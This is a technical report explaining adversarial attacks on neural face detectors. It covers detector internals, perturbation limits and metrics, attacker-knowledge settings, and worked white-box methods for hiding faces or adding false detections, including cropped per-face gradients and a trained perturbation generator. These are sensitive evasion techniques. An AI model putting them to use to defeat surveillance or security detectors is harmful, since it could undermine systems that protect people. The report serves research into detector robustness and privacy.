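# Adversarial attacks on face detectors and how they transfer across white-box, gray-box and black-box settings

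## What does a face detector compute, and what counts as fooling it?

A face detector is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that finds the faces in an image. It outputs a rectangular box for each face, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Face recognition, photo tagging, expression analysis and many kinds of video surveillance begin with this step. An adversarial attack on a face detector is a small, deliberate change to the image that makes the detector miss faces or detect faces where there are none, while a person notices little or nothing.

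Adversarial attacks were first used against image classifiers, networks that assign a single label to a whole picture. Yang, Wiliem and colleagues (2017) extended them to deep face detectors in *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks*, and believed they were the first to do so. They were motivated by security, because a surveillance system that depends on a face detector is vulnerable if someone can defeat the detector, and by privacy, because people could use the same weakness to keep a server from harvesting their faces. In *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) aimed to disrupt face-swapping software, which uses a detector to collect the many cropped photos it needs of its victim. The result of an attack depends on whether the attacker knows everything about the detector (the white-box setting), part of it (gray-box), or neither its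 architecture nor its weights, the numbers fixed by training (black-box).

### From pixels to boxes

*S³FD* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) described a detector that attack studies have used ever since. Suppose the detector receives a photo of 640 × 640 pixels.

The photo first goes through the detector's backbone, a general image network that turns pixels into features. These features are grids of numbers in which each cell summarises a patch of the image. In S³FD the backbone is VGG16, a network originally built to classify photographs. S³FD adds some layers after VGG16 and uses six grids in total. The finest grid has one cell for every 4 pixels along each side of the image, and the coarsest has one for every 128.

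Each cell has a candidate box, called an anchor, which is a square of fixed size, from 16 pixels wide on the finest grid to 512 on the coarsest. The photo has 34,125 anchors, 25,600 of them on the finest grid, because a small face could be anywhere. For each anchor, the network computes a face score and four numbers that shift and stretch the square to fit the face. The arithmetic comes from *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). For an anchor with centre x_a and width w_a, the network outputs t_x and t_w, and the predicted box has centre x_a + t_x · w_a and width w_a · exp(t_w). Vertical position and height work the same way. For a 64-pixel anchor, t_x = 0.25 moves the box 16 pixels to the right, and t_w = 0.18 widens it to about 77 pixels.

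Nearly all of these candidates are useless, since over 99.8% of the anchors lie on background. S³FD drops every box that scores below 0.05 and keeps the 400 highest-scoring boxes from the rest. Several of these usually sit on the same face, so the detector uses intersection over union (IoU) to tell duplicates from neighbouring faces. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For example, if one 100 × 100 pixel box lies 20 pixels to the right of another and 20 pixels lower, the two share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,400 = 13,600, which gives an IoU of 0.47.

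Non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. S³FD sets the limit at 0.3, which would remove one of the two boxes in the example, while a limit of 0.7 would keep both. The detector outputs at most 200 boxes.

Finally, the detector drops any detection that scores below a confidence threshold set by whoever uses it. A threshold of 0.5 is common. The software library uniface uses it for the detector SCRFD, *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) used it with the small detector YuNet, and Li and colleagues used it for their attack. An attacker only needs to move a score across this threshold. At 0.5, a face whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.49 disappears from the output, and a patch of wallpaper whose score rises from 0.01 to 0.51 is reported as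 a face.

### Single-stage detectors, two-stage detectors and cascades

S³FD is a single-stage detector, which scores and adjusts every anchor in one pass through the network. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector that several groups have retrained on faces, works in two stages. A small proposal network first scores about 20,000 anchors in an image of 1000 × 600 pixels. Non-maximum suppression cuts these to roughly 2,000 proposals, and in testing Ren and colleagues kept only the 300 highest-scoring ones. The second stage uses the backbone's features inside each proposal to classify the region again and refine its box.

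According to *RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019), single-stage designs run faster than two-stage ones and find more of the faces, but risk more false alarms and less exact boxes. RetinaFace is single-stage and tiles a 640 × 640 pixel image with 102,300 anchors, three times as many as S³FD. It outputs five landmarks as well as the box: the eye centres, the nose tip and the corners of the mouth.

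MTCNN, an older design, is a cascade. Three networks run one after another, and each refines the candidates that the previous one let through.

| Detector | Design | Backbone in the studies named here |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | VGG16, ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 |
| S³FD | single-stage | VGG16 |
| PyramidBox | single-stage | VGG16 or ResNet-50 |
| RetinaFace | single-stage | ResNet-152, ResNet-50 or MobileNet |
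| DSFD | single-stage | VGG16 or ResNet-152 |
| YOLO5Face | single-stage | ShuffleNetV2 |
| MTCNN | cascade | three networks of its own |

Detectors with the same name can therefore have different backbones, which matters when an attacker has to guess the backbone. The range of backbones is narrow, though. Li and colleagues examined 29 leading methods on the results board of WIDER FACE, the standard benchmark, which has 32,203 images and 393,703 labelled faces. The best results came from 23 methods that all used VGG or ResNet. Five years later, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) counted four backbone families on that board in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, a follow-up paper with the same main title. The two new families were the lightweight MobileNet and ShuffleNet.

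Many of these detectors are old but still in use. *Weave Mamba Fusion* (Kim and Jung, 2026) compares a new detector with RetinaFace, DSFD, TinaFace and SCRFD. On the hardest part of WIDER FACE, RetinaFace scores 91.4% with 29.5 million parameters and the new model scores 87.1% with 0.34 million, so the recent progress there is mostly in size. *InfantFace* (Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for hospital wards built on YOLOv11, a general-purpose single-stage design, and compares it with MTCNN, SCRFD and DSFD. The open-source recognition library deepface offers MTCNN, RetinaFace, YuNet, Google's MediaPipe and several YOLO versions, and uses OpenCV's detector by default. The face-swapping program faceswap includes RetinaFace.

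### Detection, recognition and deepfake detection

Three tasks with similar names need keeping apart, because evidence about one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

Face detection locates the faces in an image. Face recognition identifies whose they are, usually by turning each cropped face into a list of numbers and comparing that list with stored ones. Recognition normally depends on detection, and Deng and colleagues found that better boxes from the detector RetinaFace improved the results of ArcFace, a recognition method. An attack on the detector can therefore leave the recogniser with no face to identify, while an attack on the recogniser leaves the box in place and changes the name assigned to the face.

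Deepfake detection classifies each face or clip as genuine or synthetic, and is used only after someone has made a fake. Zhu and colleagues also want to hinder deepfakes, but they disrupt ordinary face detection before the fake is made, so that the forger's software crops the wrong regions. Results about fooling deepfake detectors therefore can't be applied to face detectors without further evidence.

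### How large the change may be

A perturbation z is the difference between the altered image and the original image x, so the altered image is x + z. Every study limits the size of z in advance, because otherwise anyone could hide a face by painting over it.

The most common measure of the size of a change is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. A limit on this norm lets an attack change every pixel, but only slightly. On a colour scale of 0 to 255, Zhu and colleagues allowed a change of 8, about 3% of the range, and noted that work on general image classification usually allows 16. Yang and colleagues allowed 20.

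The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting it caps the overall change but allows large changes to a few values, so attack strengths under L2 and L∞ are not directly comparable. Raising one colour value by 200 gives an L2 norm of 200, while shifting all 1,228,800 colour values of a 640 × 640 image by 8 gives about 8,900. An L∞ limit of 8 forbids the first change and allows the second. Li and colleagues used an L2 limit, which they stated as a mean squared error of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If their colour values ran from 0 to 1, that amounts to a typical change of about 1.8 steps out of 255.

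Neither norm measures what a person notices. To estimate that, many studies report SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two images window by window in brightness, contrast and pattern; identical images score 1. The perturbations that Li and colleagues computed against a Faster R-CNN detector scored 0.98. A rival method scored 0.91 to 0.92, and they pointed out visible skin blemishes in its images. Their own perturbation against four detectors at once also scored 0.91, so it may not be imperceptible. Zhu and colleagues instead used SSIM to measure the quality of the face-swapped output, so a low value in their tables means that the protection worked.

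An adversarial perturbation harms a detector because of its pattern, not its size. When Li and colleagues added random noise instead of an adversarial perturbation, a Faster R-CNN detector performed exactly as before.

### Why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to change only one decision per image. A face detector makes thousands of decisions per image, and several of them concern the same face. Yang and colleagues point out that if an attack suppresses only some of the boxes around a face, the detector still finds the face from another box with a high score. Detectors that handle each face size separately are even harder to fool. HR, the detector Yang and colleagues attacked, combines 25 classifiers for different scales, and a face goes undetected only if all 25 miss it.

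Faces are harder to hide from a detector when many are close together. Yang and colleagues pasted copies of a face into a blank image, 40 pixels apart, and ran a standard attack adapted from image classification. The attack hid a lone face every time, but only 18.3% of the faces when there were 81 copies. The perturbation that hides one face spills into the pixels the detector uses to detect its neighbour, where it disrupts the neighbour's perturbation. With a smaller grid and a second attack method, widening the gap from 40 to 80 pixels raised the success rate from 67.5% to 99.7%.

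Overlapping boxes around a face draw on nearly the same features, so lowering the score of one tends to lower the scores of the rest. When Yang and colleagues computed perturbations from a single box per face, they removed 93.8% of the faces in the FDDB benchmark, compared with 94.6% when they used every box.

An attacker needs only one background box to cross the threshold to create a false detection, whereas hiding a face requires suppressing every box on it. The number of candidates also makes false detections easier to create, because S³FD computes some 34,000 background boxes for a modestly sized photo. If 1% of them crossed the threshold, the detector would have about 340 false boxes before removing duplicates.

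### How to score the damage

The usual measures all start by matching the detector's boxes to real faces. A box normally counts as a true detection if its IoU with a real face is at least 0.5. The two boxes in the earlier example have an IoU of 0.47, so if one marked the real face and the other were the detector's output, they would count as one missed face and one false detection, even though the detector's box covers most of the face.

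Precision is the share of reported boxes that are true detections, and recall is the share of real faces that the detector found. Benchmarks combine them into average precision (AP). One sorts all boxes by confidence, goes down the list, and computes, in the notation of Bin-Obaid and colleagues,

AP = Σ (R_n − R_{n−1}) · P_n,

where R_n and P_n are recall and precision after the n-th point on the list. A box contributes only if it raises recall, and a false box never does. Suppose a detector finds all 100 faces in a set of images with high confidence, and then reports 500 false boxes with lower confidence. Precision at the end of the list is 100/600, or 17%. AP is still a perfect 1, because every face was already in hand before the first false box arrived.

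Li and colleagues call AP insensitive to false detections for this reason. That is true of false boxes at the bottom of the ranking, but not in general. If 100 false boxes rank ahead of the 100 faces, AP falls to about 0.31. Still, an attack that adds many moderately confident false boxes can leave AP almost unchanged if the real faces rank above them.

The F1-score, which Zhu and colleagues prefer, uses precision and recall at one fixed threshold:

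F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

In the example with 500 false boxes it drops to 0.29. Li and colleagues defined a measure of their own, data utility quality (DUQ):

DUQ = (true detections − false detections) / number of real faces.

Its maximum is 1, and it has no lower bound. The following cases all assume 100 real faces.

| Faces found | False boxes | F1 | DUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
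| 81 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 489 | 0 | −4.89 |
| 93 | 119 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| 0 | 26 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.18 | −8.00 |

The counts are invented, but Li and colleagues published the first three DUQ values. A Faster R-CNN detector scored 0.81 on clean images and −4.89 under a white-box attack (a second table in the paper prints −4.98). A detector that was not used to compute the attack went from 0.93 to −0.26. That drop does not show that the attack hid nearly all the faces, because −0.26 can result from 93 faces found and 119 false boxes, in which case the attack hid no one, or from no faces found and 26 false boxes. Even −4.89 could result from 100 faces found and 589 false boxes, but in that test the AP also fell from 99.7% to 4.2%, which means that the detector lost real faces or ranked them below false ones.

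F1 alone also doesn't show how many faces a detector misses. The last two rows of the table have the same F1, but one detector misses nine faces in ten and the other misses none.

The attack success rate is easier to interpret. It is the share of cases the detector handled correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterward. It excludes earlier failures because detectors also make mistakes without an attack. On photos of newborns in hospital, for example, Bin-Obaid and colleagues measured an AP of only 0.54 for MTCNN. Some studies count images, while Yang and colleagues count faces. If an attack hides one of ten people in a group photo, the success rate is 10% when counting faces, but could be 100% when counting images if any error counts as a success. Yang and colleagues' simplest attack reduced the share of faces HR found on FDDB from 95.7% to 44.1%, a success rate of 53.9%.

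Which metric matters depends on what the attacker wants. Li and colleagues designed DUQ to spoil collections of training photos, where false detections, such as a crop of wallpaper saved as a face, also do damage. Someone trying to walk past a camera unrecorded gains nothing from false boxes elsewhere in the image if the detector still finds their face.

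## What does the attacker know in each setting?

The labels white-box, gray-box and black-box each describe a set of facts an attacker knows about the target detector, the one they want to fool. An attacker can know some of these facts without knowing others, and authors disagree about which facts each label covers.

### The separate items

The architecture of a face detector is its backbone plus the detector design around it, such as VGG16 inside S³FD. An attacker who has both the architecture and the weights can run a private copy of the detector and compute its gradients, which measure how much each score would change if a given pixel changed slightly.

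An attacker who lacks the target's weights but has its training data can train a substitute, called the source detector, on the same photos and compute the perturbation there. Pretraining matters for a similar reason. Developers often start from a network already trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, which means adjusting it to their own task. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and noted that a public pretrained model can contain hidden information about data. If its makers trained it on images much like the target's, the attacker benefits from the similarity without seeing those images.

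Preprocessing is anything done to a photo before it reaches the network, such as resizing, cropping or compression. Suppose a service shrinks a photo from 4,000 × 3,000 pixels to 640 × 480 by keeping one pixel from each small block. About one pixel in 39 remains, and an attacker who doesn't know which ones wastes most of the perturbation. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured this effect for attacks that query an image classifier. A standard attack needed an average L2 change of 3.7 against the bare classifier and 28.5 against a system that preprocessed the image first. But a few hundred queries were often enough to identify the preprocessing, after which the attacks worked as well as they had against the bare classifier.

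Preprocessing seems to weaken attacks less when they never query the target. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations on one classifier and tested them on others. The targets correctly classified 86.16% of the altered images without preprocessing and 87.79% after their usual resizing and cropping. Since every target had classified the original images correctly, preprocessing removed about one in eight of the attack's successes, though this was a basic attack that rarely succeeded even without preprocessing.

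Unlike the other items, permission to query concerns what the attacker may do. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) ranks query access to classifiers by how much information the target returns. The most informative targets return a probability for every class, less informative ones return only the few highest probabilities, and the least informative return only a label. Queries can also cost money. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), an attack using a million queries on a commercial filter for indecent images would have cost $2,400 at the time.

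### How authors use the labels

In their 2019 paper on face detectors, Li and colleagues defined the settings by what the attacker knows about the target's architecture and weights. Their gray-box attacker knows the target's backbone but not its weights, and their black-box attacker knows only that the target is a deep neural network. They knew that classifier researchers usually define a black-box attacker as one who sees the model's output, but they found no clear counterpart for detectors, which return a set of boxes instead of a single label. This difference is more a reason to adapt the usual definition than to drop it, because an attacker can learn a good deal from boxes and scores.

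*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, by contrast, equates black-box access with query access. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, also reserve "black-box" for attackers who observe the target's predictions. They call transfer attacks "grey-box", even between very different architectures. Under their definitions, the 2019 paper's black-box experiment on face detectors was grey-box, because its perturbations came from other detectors and the attack did not query the targets. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, count both query and transfer attacks as black-box, and mention a survey that separates them.

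Definitions also differ over access to training data. When the attacker has the training data but not the architecture or weights, some authors call the setting gray-box. Li, Guo and colleagues study such an attacker and call the setting black-box.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) compared two attackers that earlier work had called black-box, although one knew every feature the target computed from its input and the other knew only the raw input. The paper proposed describing attackers on four scales instead: knowledge of the features, of the learning algorithm and of the training examples, and leverage, meaning which parts of the input the attacker can change. Someone who edits a photo file has more leverage than someone who stands in front of a camera, because the first can alter every pixel and the second can alter only what they wear or hold.

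NIST (2025), the US standards agency, tried to settle the vocabulary in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2. Its definitions are as follows:

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses before training).
- A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none. They may be able to query the model but know nothing else about how its developers trained it.
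- Gray-box covers the range in between. One example is an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, which are the weights. Another knows both but lacks the training data.

The last example conflicts with NIST's description of white-box evasion attacks three pages later. Someone who downloads a detector's code and weights, but not its training photos, is a gray-box attacker under the gray-box definition but a white-box attacker under the later description, which requires only full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. The taxonomy is also inconsistent about transfer. Its overview lists transfer among the ways to attack in a black-box setting, but the detailed treatment describes black-box evasion as querying and covers transfer under a separate heading.

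In the rest of this report, we call an attacker white-box if they can compute the target's gradients, which requires the architecture and the weights but not the training photos. A gray-box attacker, unless stated otherwise, knows the backbone and the detector design but not the weights. This definition is slightly narrower than the 2019 usage for face detectors. A black-box attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights, but may be allowed to query the target, so we specify query access in each case.

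| Item | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone and detector design | known | known | unknown |
| Weights | known | unknown | unknown |
| Training data | not needed | varies between studies | unknown, but often shared in experiments |
| Pretraining | not needed | often easy to guess | unknown, but often shared in experiments |
| Preprocessing | normally known | varies between studies | unknown |
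| Permission to query | not needed | stated case by case | stated case by case |

### Four hard cases

If a product runs published weights unchanged, its maker can hide only which detector it chose from a short list, and details such as the resizing and the confidence threshold. An attacker who learns which weights the product uses can download them and then has white-box access to everything except those details.

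Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, found that reuse of this kind was common. They collected 62,822 Android apps and extracted 267 models in TensorFlow Lite, a format for running neural networks on phones. Of these models, 79.78% had the same parameters as at least one other, and 182 were identical copies from Google's Mobile Vision framework. Face detection was only one of the models' many purposes, and the figures describe the app store at that time.

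If the company fine-tunes the published weights on private photos, the attacker no longer has the product's exact weights, so the case is gray-box. The attacker still has the original weights, which is much more than knowing the name of the backbone. In the Android study, attacks that used the correct original model succeeded more than three times as often as blind attacks. Huang and Chen (2022) also call this type of attack grey-box in *Smart App Attack*.

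Li and colleagues designed their gray-box test for face detectors with fine-tuning in mind. The source was a Faster R-CNN detector trained on WIDER FACE. The target had the same architecture and was trained on WIDER FACE plus the 2,845 images of FDDB, so it had learned from every photo used to train the source, as a fine-tuned copy of the source would. If a company trained the same architecture from scratch on only its own photos, an attacker would know far less about the detector. That setting would also be called gray-box, but the test does not measure how well an attack would work there.

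A phone's camera app can fall into any of these settings. According to Huang and colleagues, most model files in Android apps were not encrypted or obfuscated, and an attacker could extract them by decompiling the app, which makes the setting white-box. Other devices keep the model in a secure enclave, hardware that protects its contents even from the phone's owner. Suya and colleagues use this as an example of a setting where the attacker cannot read the weights but can query the model without limit.

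How much the attacker learns from each query depends on the app. An app that draws boxes without scores reveals only decisions. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) gives a phone's authentication mechanism as an example of decision-only access. A passer-by in front of a stranger's phone can't even see the screen. They may still be able to buy the same phone model and study the app at home, so their knowledge also depends on preparation.

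A cloud service that returns boxes and scores is the clearest black-box case with queries. The attacker sees only the boxes left after the service's filtering, which for S³FD means at most 200 of about 34,000. If a face's score fell below the threshold, the service would not return it, and the attacker could not tell whether the detector had missed the face narrowly or by a wide margin.

Classification services often return only the highest-scoring labels. Suya and colleagues think this is the most likely setting for an attack on a deployed classifier, but they found only one earlier attack designed for it. A provider can also log queries and slow down or block a customer who sends thousands of nearly identical photos.

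Query access to a public cloud detection service is of limited use to someone who wants to protect their photos before posting them, because whoever later collects the photos may use a different detector that the owner cannot test against. For that owner, the setting is black-box without queries.

### When black-box detectors share parts with the source

In a black-box experiment, the researchers choose both the source model and the target model. The attacker is assumed to know nothing about the target, but the source may still resemble it closely. If it does, the experiment measures how well the attack works when the attacker has made a good guess about the target.

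In their black-box test, Li and colleagues computed one perturbation per image using four source detectors together: Faster R-CNN with VGG16, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101, PyramidBox with ResNet-50 and S³FD with VGG16. The three targets were Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and two versions of SSH, another single-stage face detector, with VGG16 and ResNet-50. No target was identical to a source, but the sources included both target backbones and the Faster R-CNN design. This choice is defensible because a real attacker at the time would also have guessed VGG and ResNet. However, the test doesn't measure how well the perturbations work against backbones outside those two families.

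Shared training data are even more common. Li, Guo and colleagues observe that nearly all recent transfer methods for classifiers assume the attacker has the target's training data or a source model trained on them. Suya and colleagues consider it more realistic that an attacker has many roughly similar images from the internet but none from the target's private collection. They found no attack designed for that situation.

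In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how much such overlaps can matter. They tested 60 deepfake detectors that combined six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. The size of the effect may differ for face detectors. They counted every target other than the source as black-box, and an image as a success if a perturbation from any eligible source, by either of two attack methods, made the target accept a fake as genuine.

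With all 59 other detectors as possible sources, the mean success rate was 96.37%. It fell to 64.48% when Mamede and colleagues excluded every source that had the target's backbone or was trained on all of the target's manipulated images. For AutoAttack, one of the two attack methods, the rate fell from 91.90% to 29.71%. The paper calls the attacker "black-box" in both cases.

Lost resemblance explains only part of the drop. The exclusions also left the stricter attacker with just 30 or 40 sources per target, and so fewer attempts at each image. But that attacker could still use sources that shared the target's pretraining and even some of its training data. Both success rates are upper limits because they are calculated using the best perturbation for each image. A real attacker would have to try the perturbations on the target to find the best one, and would need permission to query it.

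## How is a perturbation computed when the detector is fully known?

A white-box attacker can compute the detector's gradients and so can treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker defines a number that rises as the detector makes more errors, then changes the image in small steps to increase that number. Developers train detectors with the same calculation, but they hold the images fixed and change the weights.

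In their 2019 paper, Li and colleagues defined a number of this kind for face detectors that covers both missed faces and false detections.

### The objective

The method begins by running the detector on the original photo. Every box that scores above 0.5 counts as a real face, so the attacker doesn't have to mark the faces by hand.

The method then compares all candidate boxes with these faces. A candidate is a potential true detection if its IoU with at least one face is 0.3 or more, and a potential false detection otherwise. Li and colleagues keep duplicate boxes at this point instead of applying non-maximum suppression, because a duplicate could replace a box that the attack removes.

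The IoU limit of 0.3 is looser than the 0.5 that benchmarks normally use. A benchmark would count a box with an IoU of 0.47 as a false detection, but a crop of that box could still show most of the face. With the 0.3 limit, the attack also suppresses such boxes, as it should if the aim is to spoil a collection of face photos.

Let c_j be the face score of candidate j in the altered image x + z. Let T be the set of potential true detections, and let F be the 1,000 potential false detections with the highest scores. The attack looks for the perturbation z that maximises

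L(z) = Σ_{j in T} log(1 − c_j) + Σ_{j in F} log c_j, subject to ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε.

The sum over T rises as the scores on faces fall, and the sum over F rises as the scores on background rise. The logarithm gives most weight to boxes that the detector still classifies correctly. Lowering a face box's score from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 1.61 to L, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 adds only 0.59.

The paper prints this formula with both sums running over T, which must be a mistake. For a box that appears in both sums, log(1 − c) + log c is largest at c = 0.5, so the attack would pull every face box's score towards the detection threshold and ignore the background. The accompanying text makes clear that the second sum should cover potential false detections. The printed formula also includes a box only if its score is at least 1,000, but scores lie between 0 and 1. The 1,000 makes sense only as the number of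 boxes to keep.

### One gradient step on a toy detector

Most detectors first compute a raw score s, which can be any number, and then convert it to a confidence c = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In terms of raw scores, the gradient of the objective is

∇L = −Σ_{j in T} c_j · ∇s_j + Σ_{j in F} (1 − c_j) · ∇s_j.

Each box's weight is the distance between its score and the score the attacker wants, which is 0 for a face box and 1 for a background box.

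Suppose an image has only three pixels, each with the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the detector has two boxes with these raw scores:

- face box: s_A = 20x₁ + 10x₂ − 13
- background box: s_B = 10x₂ + 20x₃ − 19

The raw scores are 2 and −4, so the confidences are 0.88 and 0.02, and the detector reports only the face. The gradient is −0.88 × 20 = −17.6 for pixel 1, −0.88 × 10 + 0.98 × 10 = 1.0 for pixel 2, and 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 for pixel 3. Its length is 26.4, so the attacker multiplies it by 0.2/26.4 to take a step of length 0.2.

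| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −17.6 | 1.0 | 19.6 |
| Change | −0.133 | 0.008 | 0.149 |
| New value | 0.367 | 0.508 | 0.649 |

After this step, the face box has a confidence of 0.36 and the background box 0.28. The detector no longer detects the face, but it does not yet produce the false detection. The weights are now 0.36 for the face box and 0.72 for the background box, so the next step mainly affects the background box. A second step of the same length raises the background box's confidence to 0.95 and lowers the face box's to 0.13.

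Pixel 2 hardly changes in the first step because the change for the face box would darken it and the change for the background box would brighten it. The changes to the other two pixels are large enough to see. In a real photo, which has over a million colour values, many tiny changes can shift a score as far as a few large ones.

### Staying within the limit and re-running the detector

Li and colleagues describe a search, at every update, for the largest step that increases the objective without exceeding the L2 limit. In their experiments, they instead gave every step a length of 30. This fits their limit on the mean squared error if the step uses a colour scale of 0 to 255 and the limit uses a scale of 0 to 1. For a 640 × 640 pixel photo, the limit would then allow a total L2 change of about 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, which would take at least 67 steps to reach. Each step would change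 a typical colour value by about 0.03.

When the image changes, Faster R-CNN proposes different regions, and a single-stage detector's boxes shift and change rank. An attacker who targeted only the original boxes could suppress all of them and still leave the face covered by a new one. After each update, the method therefore runs the detector again, sorts the new candidate boxes into T and F, and computes a new gradient. It stops when no potential true detections remain, or after 200 updates.

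For this sorting, the method presumably keeps using the faces from the original photo as the reference. If it used the altered photo instead, it would count the false detections it had created as real faces and start suppressing them.

### Results on four detectors

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 909 images from the WIDER FACE validation set. They left out very small, heavily obscured and unusually posed faces, which are of little use for training face-swapping software. The four detectors had all been trained on the WIDER FACE training set. The attack took an average of 4.69 seconds per image on one graphics card.

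The paper compares its attack with random noise and with SSOD, an earlier attack on general object detectors that only lowers the scores of true detections. The table gives the data utility quality (DUQ) in each case, and the SSIM between the original images and those altered by the paper's attack.

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | SSOD | Li and colleagues | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.06 | −4.89 | 0.98 |
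| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.21 | −7.98 | 0.96 |
| PyramidBox, ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.74 | −19.18 | 0.96 |
| S³FD, VGG16 | 0.88 | 0.81 | −0.53 | −9.40 | 0.98 |

Random noise affected only S³FD, and only slightly. Under the attack, PyramidBox produced about 19 more false detections than true ones for every real face. This measure, DUQ, also depends on how many boxes a detector can output, so the result doesn't show that PyramidBox is the easiest detector to hide from.

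Most of the drop must come from false detections, because hiding every face without adding any false box would only bring DUQ to 0. SSOD, which has no term for background boxes, ended fairly close to 0. The full attack also hides faces, and the clearest evidence is that the average precision of the first detector in the table fell from 99.7% to 4.2%. The sum over background boxes does not help someone who only wants to go undetected, and it uses up part of the permitted change.

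The attack worked equally well on the 600 single-face images in 300-W and on a random sample of 500 images from UMDFaces. DUQ fell to between −7.95 and −17.91 on 300-W and to between −7.52 and −26.88 on UMDFaces. The clean scores on 300-W were only 0.64 to 0.81, possibly because Li and colleagues used the older detector Dlib to mark the faces. If Dlib missed a face, a correct detection of it counted as false.

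All these figures come from attacks on the detector used to compute the gradients, and the perturbations were much less effective against the other three detectors.

### Several faces in one photo

Perturbations for neighbouring faces interfere with one another. Yang and colleagues traced this to the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given score. A pixel's influence is greatest at the centre of the field and falls off towards the edges roughly like a bell curve, so the gradient for one face extends weakly to its neighbours.

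The standard attack they tested makes this tail worse because it uses only the sign of the gradient:

z ← clip(z − α · sign(∇L)),

where L is now a loss that falls as the detector stops finding faces, and clip cuts every change back to the permitted maximum. A pixel with almost no influence on any face changes by the full step α, just like a pixel in the middle of a face. This probably explains why moving the faces apart hardly helped. In a grid of 16 faces, the success rate rose only from 34% to 38.9% when the gap grew from 40 to 160 pixels. The other attack Yang and colleagues tried, DeepFool, keeps the relative sizes of the gradient, and with it a gap of 80 pixels was enough to hide nearly every face.

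Yang and colleagues solved the problem by confining each perturbation to the region around its own face. Their method repeats the following steps up to 40 times:

1. Compute the gradient for one face at a time, ignoring the others.
2. Set this gradient to zero outside a square around the face. The square is 80 pixels wide for small faces and 140 for large ones, which is enough to hold about 90% of the influence.
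3. Add up the gradients of all the faces, take the sign, and change each colour value by one step out of 255, up to a total of 20.

The detector uses the surroundings of a face as well as the face itself, so a perturbation computed separately on each cut-out face would lack the part that depends on the surroundings.

With this method, the success rate stayed above 90% even with 81 faces, compared with 18.3% for the standard attack. Yang and colleagues also tested a faster version, which computes one gradient for all the faces together and then sets it to zero outside the squares. Its success rate fell from 85% with 36 faces to 51% with 81, because the tails of many neighbours had added up inside each square and cropping could not separate them. The full method avoids this but needs one backward pass for every face, which is slow for a crowd.

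On real photos, the gain depends on how crowded the images are. On FDDB, which averages fewer than two faces per image, the version that needs less computation matched the full one. Both hid about 94% of the detected faces, compared with 53.9% for the standard attack. On 1,000 images from WIDER FACE, which has many crowd scenes, the full method raised the success rate from 50.0% to 71.3% for easy faces and from 40.6% to 65.6% for hard ones, according to the paper's table. The text gives slightly lower figures, 69.8% and 61.4%. In either case, the detector still found about a third of the faces, although the attacker had full knowledge of it and could change every colour value by up to 20.

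The same interference affects two-stage detectors. Yang and colleagues attacked the proposal network of a general Faster R-CNN detector on 300 photos with about 15 objects each. The network's average recall was 7.9% after the standard attack and 2.2% after the cropped version.

Li and colleagues compute a single gradient for the whole image, so their perturbations should also interfere. The problem is probably milder in their case because they follow the gradient itself rather than its sign, and because they left very small faces out of their WIDER images. Their results don't show how much interference remains, because DUQ does not separate hidden faces from false detections.

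### Training a network to produce the perturbation

All the attacks so far start from scratch with each new photo. Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, trained a second network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation directly. The generator takes a photo as input and outputs the change to add to it. During training, the altered photo goes through a fixed Faster R-CNN detector with a VGG16 backbone, and the gradient flows back through the detector to adjust the generator's weights. The generator minimises

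‖x − x′‖² + λ · Σ_j max(Z_face,j − Z_background,j, 0),

where x′ is the altered photo and the Z values are the detector's raw scores for box j. The squared distance keeps the change small. The penalty for a box is positive as long as "face" scores higher than "background", and it vanishes once background wins. A face score of 3 and a background score of 1, for example, give a penalty of 2.

The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order. In that order, the formula would give the same box no penalty and would penalise the generator for every box on which it fooled the detector. Since the attack evidently worked, the error is probably only in the printed formula.

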